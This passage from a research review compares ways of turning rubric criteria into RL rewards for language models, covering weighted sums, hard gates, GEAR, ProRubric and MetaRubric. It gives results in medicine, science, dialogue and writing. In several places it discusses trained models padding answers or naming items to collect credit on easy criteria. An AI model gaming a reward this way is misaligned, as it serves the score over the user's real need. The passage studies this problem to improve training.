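The loss is largest in medicine. The researchers trained separate models for three other subjects and scored 200 answers in each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user, avoiding repetition and needless material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns give the share of clear preferences that went to the untrained model over the one trained on the weighted sum:

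| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

The weighted sum worked for writing, but the researchers don't know why. For dialogue, the score fell slightly, but both judges preferred the trained model. For science, the judges disagreed completely. Although DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked nearly all of the trained model's answers as repetitive or padded, it still chose them, evidently because their completeness outweighed their length.

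Naming an item earned much less in these subjects than in medicine. In science it earned nothing on average, because the criteria require things like derivations, which a model can't supply in a word. This fits the idea that the problem comes from criteria that are easy to satisfy. But the science rubrics also had far fewer criteria (7.5 per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects), and four subjects are too few to separate the effect of how easy the criteria are from the effect of how many there are.

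Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough surveys of a topic, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). Averaged over seven benchmarks in all four subjects, ProRubric was ahead by 1.3 points. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### The cost of all-or-nothing scoring

If a reward gives nothing until every criterion holds, a weak model may never receive any. Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently. If all ten must hold, there is a 99% chance that all eight answers to a question will score zero, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. That chance falls to about 7% if the criteria are split into groups of four, three and three, and each group earns credit only when all its criteria hold. A weighted sum of the ten criteria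 would almost always produce different scores among the eight answers.

In the most extreme case tested in ProRubric, each rubric was merged into one group. For 63% to 66% of questions, all the answers then earned the same reward, so those questions gave no training signal. The merged version still matched ProRubric on appropriateness (36.9), but its coverage was slightly lower, at 33.5 against 35.0. That drop is surprisingly small given how much signal was lost, though the merged version would also have needed more training to reach the same number of useful comparisons.

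Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found a clearer cost. Their concern is criteria that depend on one another. An answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence well, for instance, if its facts are wrong. They compared a weighted sum with a hard gate, which gives a dependent criterion no credit when its prerequisite fails, and with GEAR, their own softer method. These are averages over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law:

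| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum on every benchmark with both models. GEAR instead multiplies a criterion's score *p*ᵢ by a factor for each prerequisite *j*:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j}\left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here *q̂*ⱼ is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't, set at 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. Suppose the use of evidence scores 0.9, but there is only a 10% chance that the facts are right. A strong prerequisite lowers the score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The sum would leave it at 0.9, and a hard gate would reduce it to zero.

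The soft version is less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite no longer removes all credit for the criteria that depend on it. Lv and colleagues' results show that hard gates can slow learning. But their medical score measures coverage, which rose in the ProRubric experiment while appropriateness fell, so the results don't show whether soft gates prevent padding.

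Hard gates may do less harm when rubrics are short. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, had already warned that extra criteria could make up for failures on essential ones. They trained a vision-language model with rubrics of about three criteria per task. An answer earned nothing if it failed one essential criterion or only partly met two. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to as much as 78.2, compared with 77.4 for ordinary training on the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues report no version without the gate, so other parts of the method could explain the gain.

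Yes-or-no verdicts lose information even before anyone combines them. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared them with graded scores based on how confident the judge was in each verdict. On one dataset, summing the graded scores ranked a whole set of answers correctly 75% of the time. Summing the yes-or-no verdicts did so 31% of the time, largely because answers tied.

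When a judge gives graded scores and is very confident about easy criteria but unsure about a vital one, the easy criteria move the total more, even with equal weights. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same influence made the rankings worse, partly because it also magnified the judge's errors on the criteria it was unsure about. Fan and colleagues got better results by capping how much any one criterion could add to the score gap between two answers. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so an answer that misses only the vital criterion still ranks above one that misses two minor ones.

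### Changing the weights during training

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, keeps the weighted sum but revises it as the model learns. It sorts criteria by importance, from "nice to have" to "must have" and things the answer must avoid. After each stage of training, a judge measures how often the model fails each type. If *L*_g is the failure rate for type *g* and *L̄* is the average, the method updates an adjustment τ_g and the weight as follows:

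$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L}), \qquad w = \omega\, e^{\tau_g}$$

Here ω is the starting weight and η sets the step size. If the model fails 60% of the "must have" criteria and an average of 40% across all types, a step size of 1 raises the weight of the "must have" criteria by about 22%. Limits on the adjustments stop a "nice to have" criterion from overtaking a "must have" one. The method also rewrites vague criteria, and accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge's judgments closer to those of a stronger panel without changing the requirement.

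This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which a person keeps revising the objective. Easy criteria earn less reward as the AI model masters them.

Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. Another version of GRPO achieved much of that gain without changing the rubric, reaching 76.6%. On the hardest HealthBench questions, that version scored 13.3, slightly higher than MetaRubric's 13.0.

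The timing of the revisions seems to matter. Keeping the original wording and weights throughout lowered the score on those HealthBench questions by 3.2 points. Training a fresh model on the final, revised rubric raised its score only from 8.8 to 9.0. A rubric that suits a model late in training may therefore be a poor one to start with, which could help explain why fixed weights had no effect in the ProRubric experiments. Each result comes from a single run, and none measures whether the important advice is easy to find.
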